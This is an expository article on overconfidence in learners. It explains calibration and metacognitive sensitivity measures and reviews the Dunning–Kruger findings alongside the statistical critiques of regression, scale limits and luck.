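# Overconfidence in people learning a skill, and whether confidence should track accuracy

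## What does it mean for confidence to match accuracy?

Overconfidence is the tendency to be surer of one's answers, abilities or standing than the results justify. Psychologists study it mostly with quizzes in which people answer questions and state how sure they are of each answer. The researcher then checks how often answers given with the same degree of certainty are right. Overconfidence is part of the study of metacognition, the capacity to monitor and judge one's own thinking.

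It is harder to judge whether confidence matches accuracy in learners because both are changing. A student in the third week of a statistics course usually gets more answers right than in the first week and feels surer of them, but accuracy and confidence need not rise at the same rate. *The future of metacognition research* (Katyal and Fleming, 2024) illustrates the harm a mismatch can do with the example of a student who wrongly believes they have studied enough, and so fails an exam they could have passed. Researchers disagree about why beginners' confidence exceeds their skill, whether practice closes the gap, and whether a sensible learner would keep confidence level with accuracy at every stage. Those disputes are hard to follow without knowing how researchers measure confidence and what they count as a match.

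### Asking people how sure they are

The most direct method is to ask for a probability. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, put 500 questions to their participants, each with two possible answers: whether Las Vegas or Miami has more inhabitants, for instance. Participants chose an answer and wrote down the probability that it was right, from .50 to 1.0. The instructions explained that .6 means about six chances in ten, and that a pure guess deserves .50, since half of all guesses between two options come out right. (With four options the floor would be 25%.)

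Overconfidence is then average confidence minus the share of answers that are right, and a negative result means underconfidence. In that experiment, the twelve people with no training in judging probabilities gave an average confidence of 74.1% and got 68.4% of answers right, so they were overconfident by 5.7 percentage points. Some of their worst errors don't show up in the average. They claimed complete certainty on 22% of their answers, and 15% of those were wrong.

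Many experiments instead use a rating scale, say from 1 for a guess to 4 for very sure. Ratings are quick to give, but Fleming and Lau point out in *How to measure metacognition* (2014) that a rating of 4 means little outside the experiment, whereas anyone can check a stated probability of 70% against the share of answers that were right. Ratings can still show whether a person is surer of their right answers than of their wrong ones. Rahnev cautions in *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making* (2026) that a person may look overconfident merely because they habitually give high numbers, which applies to probabilities as well as ratings.

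Researchers can also wait until the end of a test and ask people to estimate their score ("how many did you get right?") or their rank ("what percentage of the class did you beat?"). These questions concern a whole performance. Confidence in a single answer is called local confidence, and confidence in one's ability at a task as a whole is called global confidence. Rouault and Fleming (2020), in *Formation of global self-beliefs in the human brain*, describe local confidence as a momentary feeling that accompanies a decision and global confidence as an estimate of one's skills. In the three experiments of *Forming global estimates of self-performance from local confidence*, people used their confidence on individual trials to judge how well they were doing at a new task, with or without feedback. But a learner can doubt many individual answers and still think they are good at the subject,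 so evidence about one kind of confidence does not necessarily apply to the other.

### Three things called overconfidence

Moore and Healy's *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008) showed that researchers had been using "overconfidence" for three different errors. On a ten-question quiz, a student who thinks he got five right when he got three has overestimated his performance. A student who thinks she got the best score in the class, when half the class beat her, has overplaced herself. Overprecision is being too certain that one knows the truth, whatever that truth is. If a hundred students are each at least 90% sure that they scored below five, and twenty of them scored above five, they are overprecise, even though they are too sure that they did badly.

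The first two errors have simple formulas. Overestimation is the score a person believes they got minus the score they got. For overplacement, Moore and Healy take the lead a person believes they have over someone else and subtract the lead they really have:

overplacement = (believed own score − believed other's score) − (actual own score − actual other's score)

The correction matters because some people who think they are better than others are right.

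Moore and Healy had 82 students take 18 ten-question trivia quizzes of easy, medium or hard difficulty. After each quiz, before seeing any answers, students assigned a probability to each of the eleven possible scores, once for themselves and once for a randomly chosen earlier participant. On easy quizzes they scored 8.86 on average and estimated 8.64, while on hard ones they scored 0.71 and estimated 1.50. Relative to others, they overrated themselves by about half a point on easy quizzes and underrated themselves by 1.36 points on hard ones. On hard quizzes, then, students typically overestimated their own scores but underestimated how well they compared with others. A finding that beginners "overrate themselves" is therefore ambiguous until one knows which comparison the researcher made.

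Students were consistently overprecise. Moore and Healy calculated the range of scores to which each student had assigned roughly 90% of the probability, and the true score fell inside that range only 73% of the time. That figure rose from 55% before students saw the questions to 86% after they answered them.

Most studies measure confidence answer by answer. In these studies, when a question has two options, being too sure that one's answer is right is both an overestimate of one's performance and an excess of certainty, and no analysis can separate the two. This may be why, as Moore and Healy note, people look more overconfident when they state a probability for each answer than when they estimate how many they got right. In the literature on learners, "overconfidence" without qualification usually means average confidence minus average accuracy, which can reflect both overestimation and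 excess certainty.

### Two learners with the same score

Suppose two learners, Ruth and Owen, each answer ten four-option questions and get six right. Ruth says she is 60% sure of every answer. Owen says he is 90% sure of each of his six correct answers and 50% sure of each of his four wrong ones. Which of them is the better judge of what they know?

Ruth's average confidence is 60%, the same as her accuracy, so her overconfidence is zero. Owen's average is (6 × 90 + 4 × 50) / 10 = 74%, which makes him overconfident by 14 points. Ruth does better on that measure, but her confidence wouldn't help her decide which answers to check before handing in the test, while Owen could use his to find his four mistakes.

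Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated person gives answers with 70% confidence, 70% of them are right. Ruth is perfectly calibrated, but Owen is not, because his 90% answers were all right and his 50% answers were all wrong. Metacognitive sensitivity is a separate property. It is how well a person's confidence distinguishes their right answers from their wrong ones, regardless of their average confidence. Fleming and Lau recommend measuring it by how far the confidence ratings for right and wrong answers overlap. One such measure is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Owen scores 100% and Ruth scores 50%, which is what coin-flipping would give.

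The Brier score, which was developed to check weather forecasts, combines both properties in one number. Each right answer counts as 1 and each wrong answer as 0. The score is the average squared difference between these values and the stated confidence, so lower is better. Ruth's score is (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.24, and Owen's is (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.5²) / 10 = 0.106.

The squaring gives people a reason to state their honest probability. If an answer has a true chance q of being right and a person states f, their expected score is q(1 − q) + (f − q)². Only the second part depends on f, and it is zero when f = q, which gives the best expected score. Experimenters can therefore pay people by such a rule without giving them a reason to overstate or understate their confidence. Moore and Healy paid their students for their score estimates in a similar way.

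A third learner, Dina, also gets six right, but she has some firm misconceptions. She says 90% on her four wrong answers and 40% on her six right ones. Her average confidence is 60%, the same as her accuracy, so her overconfidence is zero even though she is much surer of her wrong answers than of her right ones.

| | Ruth | Owen | Dina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the six right answers | 60% | 90% | 40% |
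| Confidence in the four wrong answers | 60% | 50% | 90% |
| Average confidence | 60% | 74% | 60% |
| Overconfidence | 0 | +14 points | 0 |
| Right answer carries the higher confidence | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.106 | 0.54 |

Dina's average confidence equals her accuracy, so subtracting one from the other shows no overconfidence, just as it does for Ruth. Some writers would call her calibrated. In *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging*, for example, Pournaghdali, Cheng and colleagues (2026) count a person as calibrated if they think they got 75% right and did get 75% right, even if they are mistaken about which answers were right. But she is badly calibrated under the stricter definition used by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, who call freedom from over- and underconfidence a "necessary (but not sufficient)" condition for good calibration.

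The Brier score has a blind spot of its own, which matters a good deal for learners. Fleming and Lau describe how it splits into three parts:

Brier score = outcome variance + calibration error − resolution

Outcome variance is the share of right answers times the share of wrong ones, which is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for everybody in the table. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each level of confidence and the share of answers at that level that were right. Resolution is how much accuracy differs between levels of confidence. Ruth has no calibration error and no resolution, so her Brier score is 0.24. Owen's calibration error adds 0.106 to his score, but his resolution subtracts the full 0.24, leaving 0.106. If Ruth practises until she gets nine out of ten right, and says 90% every time, her score drops to 0.09, better than Owen's, though she still can't tell which answer is wrong.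 Her score improves because outcome variance shrinks as accuracy rises above one half.

Sensitivity also depends on skill. A complete beginner who guesses will get some answers right by luck, but will have no basis for being surer of those than of the others. Fleming and Lau therefore distinguish sensitivity from metacognitive efficiency, which is a person's sensitivity relative to the best that somebody of the same skill could achieve. A value of 0.7 means that 30% of the usable evidence is lost when the person rates their confidence. Katyal and Fleming cite later studies in which simply giving higher ratings inflated this ratio.

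One overall self-rating is not enough to recover these quantities. A person who rates their memory 8 out of 10 and then does poorly on a memory test may be unable to notice their lapses, or may dislike giving themselves low marks. Fleming and Lau raise this objection to the single self-ratings behind the Dunning–Kruger pattern, in which low scorers overestimate their standing most. Even with a confidence rating for each answer, measuring calibration takes many answers, because calibration is a long-run property. Someone whose every answer has a 60% chance of being right will get exactly six out of ten only about a quarter of the time.

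### Hard questions and easy ones

Difficulty has a large effect on all of these comparisons. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tested for it by fixing the difficulty of the questions in advance, because sorting them by how many participants got them wrong would have exaggerated the effect. Each question depended on two numbers, such as two populations or two distances, and they classed it as hard if the numbers were close together. Participants got 81.4% of the easy questions right and 57.8% of the hard ones. They were notably overconfident on the hard set, or at least much less underconfident than on the easy set, where ten of the twelve untrained people were underconfident. Confidence changed too little with difficulty, and the untrained group's confidence differed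 by only about four points for every ten-point difference in accuracy between the two sets.

The cause of this pattern is disputed, and some explanations treat it as what a rational person would show. Whatever its cause, it complicates any claim that one group is better calibrated than another. In a study by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, a group they had earlier trained with feedback on its calibration was clearly the best calibrated on the full set of 500 questions. But each group had a level of difficulty at which its over- and underconfidence would cancel out, about 78% correct for the untrained people and 63% for the trained. The trained group got 67% right on this test, close to its own level, so it may simply have been lucky in the difficulty of the questions, as Lichtenstein and Fischhoff conceded.

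The same problem arises whenever beginners and experts take the same test, because it is hard for the beginners and easy for the experts. The hard–easy effect alone would tend to make the beginners overconfident and the experts underconfident.

### Different people, or one person over time

Comparing beginners with experts on equally difficult tasks would still not show whether learning reduces overconfidence. Suppose a hundred people take up chess. Half of them overrate their moves by 20 points, half judge them accurately, and this never changes. Within a year the overconfident half lose too many games and give up. A researcher who surveys the newcomers finds average overconfidence of 10 points, and one who surveys the players with a year's experience finds none. Someone comparing the two surveys could conclude that a year of chess cures overconfidence, even though no player's judgement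 has improved.

The example assumes that some people are lastingly more confident than others, and there is some evidence for this. For *Is Overconfidence a Trait?*, two research teams with opposing views on the question agreed on their tests in advance, then gave 942 American adults tasks on which performance was ostensibly random. People who expected to do well on one task tended to expect to do well on the others, though they had little reason to. Li, Hale and Moore (2025), in *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, found more mixed evidence, with some stability across subjects and over time but little agreement between different measures of the same form of overconfidence. A modest lasting difference is enough to distort a snapshot if it affects who keeps practising.

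Confidence and accuracy can also be related differently across people than within one person. Otomo and Kawachi (2026), in *Confidence–performance relationships in prospective and retrospective metacognition across local and global judgments*, had 26 volunteers look for a higher-contrast striped patch among six, hundreds of times, and rate their confidence either before or after performing. People with higher average confidence did better on average, whether they gave the rating before or after. But when they gave it before, changes in a person's confidence had no statistically significant relation to how well that person then performed. The experiment was small and gave no feedback, so it did not study learning. Still, a researcher with only the averages could easily have concluded that people can tell in advance when they are about to do well.

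In discussing training, Moore and Healy cite one study in which beginning drivers thought themselves worse than average and another, from 17 years earlier, in which experienced drivers thought themselves better than average. They interpret the difference as a change that comes with experience. They may well be right, but the two studies questioned different drivers. To find out how practice affects confidence, researchers have to question the same learners repeatedly as they improve.

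## What did Kruger and Dunning find, and how much of it is a statistical artefact?

In the best-known study of skill and overconfidence, *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) gave Cornell University undergraduates tests of humour, logic and grammar and asked them how well they had done. They compared the strongest students with the weakest, rather than following learners as they improved. The weakest typically thought they were at least average. Kruger and Dunning concluded that people who lack a skill also lack what they need to notice their errors. Critics have objected ever since that the method would give much the same result if weak and strong students were equally good at judging themselves.

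### Four tests of Cornell students

In the first study, 65 students rated how funny 30 jokes were. Kruger and Dunning scored the students by how closely their ratings matched those of a panel of professional comedians. Each student then estimated their own ability to recognise what is funny, as a percentile. Kruger and Dunning divided the students by score into four roughly equal groups (quartiles) and plotted each group's average estimate beside its average actual percentile. Students in the bottom quartile were at the 12th percentile on average but estimated that they were at the 58th. Those in the top quartile slightly underestimated their percentile.

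Humour is partly a matter of taste, so the other studies used questions with definite right answers. One test had 20 logic questions from a guide to the American law school admission test, another had 20 grammar questions, and the last had ten card problems called Wason selection tasks. For example, four cards show A, 7, B and 4, and the student must say which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. The answer is A and 4, because an even number behind the A or a vowel behind the 4 would break the rule. In these studies students also estimated how many questions they had got right. The table gives the averages for the bottom quartile of each study.

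| Test | Students in study | Actual percentile | Estimated percentile | Questions right | Questions they thought were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 65 | 12 | 58 | – | – |
| Logic questions | 45 | 12 | 62 | 9.6 of 20 | 14.2 |
| Grammar | 84 | 10 | 61 | 9.2 of 20 | 12.9 |
| Card problems | 140 | 13 | 53 | 0.3 of 10 | 5.5 |

The weakest students overestimated both their scores and their rank. On the grammar test, students in the top quartile averaged the 89th percentile but guessed the 70th, although their estimates of their own scores were nearly right (16.9 against an actual 16.4). They had apparently overrated everybody else. Four to six weeks later, Kruger and Dunning brought back the top and bottom grammar students and had them mark five classmates' tests. The top students then raised their estimates of their own rank, while the bottom students did not lower theirs. The bottom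 students' marks also correlated less with the true scores (.37, against .66 for the top students).

Kruger and Dunning called the bottom quartile "incompetent", meaning only that these students did worse than their peers. The students were undergraduates at a selective university who had been reading and writing English for years, so they were hardly beginners. The 1999 paper also did not contain the popular drawing in which confidence rises sharply to a "Mount Stupid" and then collapses as experience grows. McIntosh and Della Sala (2022), in *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, call that drawing an artistic invention.

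### Why weak students might not notice their errors

Kruger and Dunning's explanation is that in many subjects people need the same knowledge to do a task and to judge whether they did it well. Someone who doesn't know that a verb agrees with its subject may write "the list of names are long", and won't notice the mistake on rereading. People usually choose the answer that seems most reasonable to them, so if they can't see that it is wrong, they will assume it is right. Kruger and Dunning call this a dual burden, because people who lack the knowledge make mistakes and also fail to notice them.

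Kruger and Dunning did not think unskilled people overrate themselves at everything. A golfer may know a great deal about the swing and still see that a shot has gone badly wrong. People also need to know enough to come up with a plausible answer before they overrate themselves, which is why hardly anyone overestimates their ability to translate Slovenian proverbs. On this account, a complete novice need not be overconfident.

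*The Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Dunning, 2011) describes an experiment that gives some evidence that people's errors can be hidden from them. Psychology graduate students criticised the methods of four studies, into which the experimenters had put varying numbers of flaws, and then rated their own performance. They gave no weight to the flaws they had missed. When the experimenters pointed these out, the students lowered their ratings of their skill in research methods, except for skills related to their own research.

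The most important evidence in the 1999 paper comes from the card problems. After the test, half of the 140 students, chosen at random, spent about ten minutes on a training packet that explained how to solve such problems, while the others did an unrelated task. All of them then marked which of their own test answers they thought were right. In the bottom quartile, the 19 trained students correctly judged whether their answers were right or wrong for 9.3 of the ten problems on average, compared with 3.5 for the 18 untrained students. The trained students lowered their estimate of their score from 5.3 to 1.0 and of their percentile on the test from 51 to 32. The untrained students left their percentile estimate unchanged and raised their estimated score from 5.8 to 6.3.

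Random assignment makes this good evidence that the training changed how students judged their work, but it is less clear how far the result extends. The untrained students marked fewer of their own answers correctly than the five in ten they could expect from flipping a coin. They had got almost everything wrong and believed most of it was right, which suggests that they were applying the same mistaken rule to every problem. They resembled Dina, who was surest of her wrong answers. The packet taught the correct rule, which a student could use to recognise nearly every earlier error at once. On a grammar test, where one person's errors come from many separate gaps in knowledge, ten minutes of teaching would probably reveal far fewer.

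### How luck can produce the same plot

Suppose that a test score is the sum of two parts:

score = skill + luck

Skill here means the score a person would get on average over many such tests. Luck covers everything else, such as a good guess or a question that happened to come up in last night's revision. It averages zero, has nothing to do with skill, and accounts for half of the variance in scores. Measure everything in points above or below the class average. If skill and luck both follow bell curves, then

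average skill of people who score x = x × (variance of skill ÷ variance of score) = 0.5x

People who score far below average tend to be both less skilled and unlucky, so their skill is on average half as far below the mean as their score.

Now suppose everyone in the class knows their own skill exactly and, before the test, predicts a score equal to it. People who go on to score 1.5 points below the mean will have predicted 0.75 below it, on average, so they look overconfident by 0.75 points. People who score 1.5 above the mean will have predicted 0.75 above it, on average, so they look underconfident by the same amount, even though both groups judged their skill correctly.

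The problem is that the researcher uses the same score to decide who is unskilled and to check people's estimates. Feld, Sauermann and De Grip (2017), in *Estimating the Relationship between Skill and Overconfidence*, point out that bad luck on the test then makes a person look both less skilled and more overconfident. In this example, overestimation falls by half a point for each extra point scored, even though skill and overconfidence are unrelated.

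Kruger and Dunning anticipated this objection. They conceded that regression to the mean "virtually guarantees" some overestimation among the lowest scorers, but they argued that it should produce errors of equal size at the top and the bottom, whereas their bottom quartile was nearly four times as miscalibrated as their top one. In *Unskilled, Unaware, or Both?* (2002), Joachim Krueger (not Justin Kruger) and Ross Mueller argue that this asymmetry arises because people also tend to think they are better than average. If every student in the example adds half a point to their prediction out of general optimism, the errors at the bottom grow and those at the top shrink.

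| Score | Prediction if everyone knows their skill | Error | Prediction with half a point of optimism | Error | Prediction with half a point of pessimism | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | −0.75 | +0.75 | −0.25 | +1.25 | −1.25 | +0.25 |
| −0.5 | −0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.75 | −0.75 | −0.25 |
| +0.5 | +0.25 | −0.25 | +0.75 | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| +1.5 | +0.75 | −0.75 | +1.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | −1.25 |

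The optimism columns reproduce Kruger and Dunning's plot. Scores rise steeply from the weakest group to the strongest, predictions rise gently, and the two lines cross near the top. The weakest group's error is five times as large as the strongest group's, although everybody has the same half-point bias. Krueger and Mueller found that the errors in their own data were no longer lopsided once they statistically removed either regression to the mean or the better-than-average tendency.

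A second test removes the artefact. Researchers sort people by their score on test one and compare their predictions with their scores on test two, where their luck is new. People who scored 1.5 below the mean on test one will average 0.75 below it on test two, which is what they predicted. If everyone is also optimistic by half a point, every group overestimates by that same half point. If the lowest scorers on test one still overestimate more than others on test two, bad luck on test one cannot be the reason.

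Kruger and Dunning asked students for their estimates after the test, when they may already know something about their luck. A student can tell whether the topics she revised came up, though not whether her guesses were right. Feld and colleagues show that this knowledge probably makes the artefact smaller than in the example, but does not remove it as long as some luck remains unknown.

### Using a second measure of skill

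Krueger and Mueller gave their participants two tests and measured overestimation on one and skill on the other. They found no Dunning–Kruger pattern, and no support for Kruger and Dunning's finding, from the card problems, that differences in metacognitive skill link low scores to overestimation. But as Feld and colleagues note, the tests were poor measures of skill. Scores on the two difficult tests correlated only .17 with each other, and scores on the two easy tests .56. If luck made up half the variance in scores, two such tests should correlate .5, so a correlation of .17 implies that luck makes up more than four-fifths of the variance. Sorting people by such scores is close to sorting them at random, which could easily hide a real difference between the skilled and the unskilled.

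Feld and colleagues had a better second measure of skill, students' average grade in their first year. They asked economics students at Maastricht University to predict their grade, on a scale from 0 to 10, in an exam four weeks away, and offered a chance of a €20 voucher to those who came within a quarter of a point. The 67 students with complete records predicted 7.07 on average and got 6.45. In the raw data, each extra grade point on the exam went with 0.77 points less overestimation. When Feld and colleagues used the first-year average, most of it based on eight courses, to isolate the part of the exam grade that reflected lasting skill, the figure fell to 0.60. Luck had therefore exaggerated the pattern, but most of it remained.

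The sample is small and comes from a single course, and the first-year average is an imperfect instrument because students who were lucky in their first year may have grown more confident as a result. Feld and colleagues think this effect would be small and would make them understate the link between low skill and overconfidence.

Even when a second test removes the luck in the first, the result doesn't show that weak students have poorer insight, because the second test doesn't make people's self-estimates any more precise. Suppose nobody knows their own skill very well, and everyone hedges by predicting a grade close to the usual one. Weak students will then predict too high and strong students too low, although neither group knows its own skill better than the other. McIntosh and Della Sala compare this with height and weight. The shortest people in a group will usually rank higher for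 weight than for height because the two are imperfectly related, so there is no need to explain why short people are "relatively overweight".

### Hard tests, limited scales and curved lines

If general optimism makes the bottom group look worst at judging themselves, general pessimism should make the top group look worst. Katherine Burson and colleagues tested this in 2006, as McIntosh and Della Sala describe. Burson's team made quiz questions harder by requiring very precise answers, and people responded by rating themselves pessimistically. The worst performers estimated their standing fairly accurately and the best greatly underestimated theirs, much as in the last columns of the table above. This agrees with Moore and Healy's finding that people place themselves too low relative to others on hard quizzes. A lack of insight among the unskilled cannot explain why the best performers made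 the largest errors.

The limits of the scale are another source of error. Someone whose work deserves 2 out of 100 can hardly underestimate it, and someone who deserves 98 can hardly overestimate it, so even random errors will mostly be overestimates at the bottom and underestimates at the top. In *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, Magnus and Peresetsky (2021) argue that this explains the whole effect. They analysed 665 economics students in Moscow who predicted their statistics grade halfway through the exam, with a bonus for coming within three points. Their model adds random error to each student's actual grade and keeps the result between 0 and 100. They report a near-perfect fit and conclude that the effect needs no psychological explanation.

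That conclusion seems too strong. The model follows the data closely at both ends of the scale only if its random errors have a standard deviation of about 30 points, but the students' actual prediction errors had a standard deviation of 13. When Magnus and Peresetsky estimated the size of the errors from the data in the standard way, they got about 13, and the resulting curve fitted well for weak students but less well for strong ones. The limits of the scale surely matter for people near them, such as the card-problem students who got 0.3 out of ten, but they can have little effect on somebody with a grade of 40.

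Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski (2020) looked for two patterns that should appear if unskilled people have less insight into their ability. Their self-estimates should scatter more widely around the trend than those of skilled people, and the trend should be flatter among the unskilled, because their estimates respond less to their real ability. Luck combined with a uniform bias would produce a straight trend and even scatter. Magnus and Peresetsky report that Gignac and Zajenkowski, using a sample from the general public, found much less evidence for the effect than Kruger and Dunning had. *Less-Intelligent and Unaware*, a study of how people estimate their own intelligence, likewise found the effect in a quartile plot but found neither a bend in the trend nor uneven scatter, and it cites the same combination of results for financial literacy. *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger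 effect in creativity* bases the conclusion in its title on people's ratings of their own creativity.

These null results would count for more if the bend were easy to detect. A much larger project suggests that it isn't.

### A model of people who mark their own answers

Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, repeated the 1999 logic and grammar tests with online workers, using the original questions as far as they could obtain them. The 3,515 people analysed on grammar got an average of 10.2 out of 20 questions right and estimated 12.5. The 3,543 analysed on logic got 9.5 right and estimated 10.9. The lowest scorers were again heavily overconfident.

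To find out why, Jansen and colleagues modelled each person as a statistician studying their own performance. The person starts with a belief about how good they are, goes through the test noticing which answers seem right, and updates the belief by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The person can be mistaken about whether an answer is right, and ε (epsilon) is the chance of such a mistake:

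chance of thinking an answer is right = (1 − ε) × chance that it is right + ε × chance that it is wrong

Here ε is the chance that a person misjudges whether an answer is right, so at 0 they always know and at 0.5 they are guessing. Suppose two people with an ε of 0.4 get 16 and 4 of 20 answers right. On average, the stronger one will think 16 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.4 = 11.2 answers are right, and the weaker one 4 × 0.6 + 16 × 0.4 = 8.8. Their scores differ by 12 questions, but their estimates differ by only 2.4. Each then adjusts their estimate towards the score they expected before the test. Weak scorers therefore overestimate and strong ones underestimate, even though both reason correctly from poor evidence and are equally bad at spotting errors.

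Jansen and colleagues compared this version, in which ε is the same for everybody, with one in which ε falls as the score rises. The second version represents the Dunning–Kruger account, in which weak performers are worse at judging whether they are right. It fitted better on both the grammar and logic tests. In the best fit for grammar, ε fell from 0.45 for someone with no right answers to 0.35 for someone with a perfect score. For logic, it fell from 0.50 to 0.35. The statistical evidence for the difference was strong. A curved line also fitted the data better than a straight one, and the smaller studies had missed this curve.

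However, letting ε vary cut the total squared error by only about 1% for grammar and 1.6% for logic, though most of that error is variation among people with the same score, which neither version is meant to explain. The two versions looked almost identical in a quartile plot. Jansen and colleagues had calculated beforehand that, if the effect was as large as in their pilot studies, even a study with 4,000 participants would favour the Dunning–Kruger version only about 80–85% of the time. A study with a few hundred people could therefore easily miss the effect. The model also infers how well people detect their errors from a single estimate of their total score, rather than from how sure they were of each answer. Jansen and colleagues note that changing the strength of people's starting beliefs has similar effects to changing ε, so the result is best taken to mean that low scorers adjust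 their self-estimates less in response to how they did.

### Dunning and his critics

In early 2022 *The Psychologist*, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, published an exchange between the two sides. McIntosh and Della Sala opened it by arguing that the quartile plot is a product of regression and the better-than-average tendency. They added, as Fleming and Lau had, that one overall self-rating cannot measure metacognition. Edward Nuhfer and colleagues asked more than a thousand people, from first-year students to professors, to assess their own competence in science in detail, and most were fairly accurate. Professors' errors varied less than students', but extreme errors were rare and were as often overestimates as underestimates.

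Dunning (2022), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, replied that Nuhfer's team had grouped people too crudely to show much. He objected that McIntosh and Della Sala had left out contrary studies, including those by Feld and colleagues and by Jansen and colleagues. He also cited his own group's work, in which the effect survived a correction for unreliable test scores. Feld and colleagues consider that correction faulty because it uses the same score to measure skill and to calculate overestimation, and they expect it to increase the bias. Dunning also described a class of 95 medical students who performed cardiopulmonary resuscitation. Of the 36 who failed, only three realised it before watching a video of themselves.

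The resuscitation example is alarming, but it doesn't compare the insight of strong and weak students. If all 95 had assumed that they passed, those who did pass would look perceptive and those who failed would look oblivious. His example of systematic mistakes is more telling. Dunning and his colleagues asked people how much £100 would grow to in 20 years at 5% compound interest. The answer is £265, but some people add £5 a year, get £200, and are quite sure of it because they have followed a definite method. People with no method are more aware that they don't know, and luck would not produce that difference.

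In *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect* (2022), McIntosh and Della Sala replied that Dunning used "the effect" sometimes for the pattern and sometimes for his explanation of it. They had never denied the pattern. They accepted that it shrinks but does not disappear when researchers avoid using the same score twice, but they attributed what remains to the imperfect link between ability and self-estimates. They read Jansen's result as support for their view, because the difference in insight accounted for so little of the pattern. On compound interest, they agreed that mistaking a wrong rule for the right one may cause genuine overconfidence. A 2023 paper on how people judge their own learning, *Blocked Presentation Leads Participants to Overutilize Domain Familiarity as a Cue*, argues that researchers have repeatedly debunked statistical artefacts as a complete explanation,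 yet the idea returns every few years. *Can the “Dunning-Kruger effect” be explained as a misunderstanding of regression to the mean?* (2021), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, asks why the statistical objection has not been more widely accepted after nearly twenty years in leading journals.

McIntosh's group has also tested whether poor insight causes the overestimation. In one experiment, people pointed at dots flashed on a touchscreen and judged their success after each attempt. Less accurate people had poorer insight into their hits and misses, as Dunning would expect. The experimenters then gave less accurate people larger dots and more accurate people smaller ones, so that everybody hit about half of them. The less accurate people still had poorer insight, but they no longer overestimated their success more than the others did. Their low hit rate, rather than their poor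 insight, had made them look overconfident.

*Skill and self-knowledge* (McIntosh, Moore and colleagues, 2022) reports a preregistered study that repeated the test with visual reasoning puzzles, because pointing at dots is very different from logic or grammar. It used 151 valid sets of data from students and graduates. Each person attempted 48 puzzles to measure their skill, then another 90, rating their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4. Weak performers' ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well. But their metacognitive efficiency, which adjusts for weak performers having less evidence to go on, was no lower than that of strong performers. Weak performers also gave lower confidence ratings. The Dunning–Kruger pattern came overwhelmingly from the performance scores, not from differences in insight.

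McIntosh and colleagues call this a refutation of the dual-burden account. For puzzles of this type, it is strong evidence that poor insight does not drive the overestimation. But a rating of 2 or 3 does not correspond to a fixed probability, so weak performers may have been less confident than strong ones and still too confident for their accuracy. The puzzles also had only two possible answers and were chosen to be moderately difficult, so people had little opportunity to be consistently wrong in the way they can be on the card problems and compound interest questions.

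### Are the most able the most overconfident?

Dawson and de Meza (2026), in *Talking the talk, not walking the walk*, go further than the other critics. Using data from thousands of participants in large replications, they corrected for randomness in both people's test scores and their estimates of those scores. According to the University of Bath, where Dawson works, they found that people in general are overconfident and that the most able are the most overconfident, which reverses the Dunning–Kruger claim.

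They had a theoretical reason to expect this. Ability is often hidden, and others judge it partly from how confident a person seems. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better, since a sincere believer shows none of the nervousness that gives a bluffer away. Dawson and de Meza argue that people still believe confident people, even if everyone does this, because inflated self-belief leads to bad decisions that harm able people less. An able manager who takes on a project slightly beyond her will probably rescue most of it, while a poor one may ruin the firm. Able people also gain more from being thought able, since they can do the job once they get it. They can therefore inflate their self-belief further, so confidence remains a sign of ability even after listeners discount it. The University of Bath's *Why evolution made us overconfident*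 compares this confidence to a peacock's tail, which only a healthy bird can carry.

Dawson and de Meza also argue that loss aversion, people's tendency to mind losses more than they value equal gains, limits the damage that overconfidence does. Others seldom see the caution that loss aversion produces, so it does not spoil the impression of confidence. Dawson and de Meza conclude that people would be worse off if they got rid of both biases.

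A positive link between ability and overconfidence would fit this theory, but it would not show that evolution produced the link by this route. The link also depends heavily on how much of the variance in scores the correction attributes to luck. Under Feld and colleagues' formula for predictions made before a test, the corrected relationship turns positive only if luck's share of that variance is larger than the raw slope. Their raw slope was 0.77, so luck would have to make up more than 77% of the variance in exam grades before the better students came out as more overconfident. Their own correction implies roughly 40%. A short multiple-choice quiz may involve much more luck than a university exam, which may be why the two corrected results point in opposite directions. Dawson and de Meza's method also differs from Feld's, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of how much depends on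 the estimate of luck.

### What survives

The pattern in the scores is beyond reasonable doubt, and it matters whatever its cause. Dunning cites a study of more than 1,100 medical students in which those who got a D+ or worse on their final exam had expected a B− on average. A student who expects a B− may stop revising, whether the gap between her expectation and her grade comes from poor insight or bad luck.

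Kruger and Dunning's claim that weak performers are worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones also holds up reasonably well. Both sides of the debate expect it, and it appears in the marking of the card problems, in the dot and puzzle experiments and, less directly, in Jansen's model. But this may not be why weak performers overestimate themselves. The best evidence that it is comes from tasks where people confidently apply a wrong rule. On other tasks, direct tests have found that it contributes little or nothing. It remains unsettled whether people with less skill, as distinct from people with low scores, are more overconfident, because Feld and colleagues and Dawson and colleagues reached opposite conclusions.

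None of these researchers followed people as they learned a skill. The closest they came was Kruger and Dunning's ten-minute training on card problems, after which students reassessed a test they had already finished. Kruger and Dunning didn't ask how confident the students would be on new problems, so their results don't show whether a student's overconfidence shrinks as she improves or first grows, as in the "beginner's bubble" that Dunning and Carmen Sanchez later reported.

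## How does confidence change while a person learns a task?

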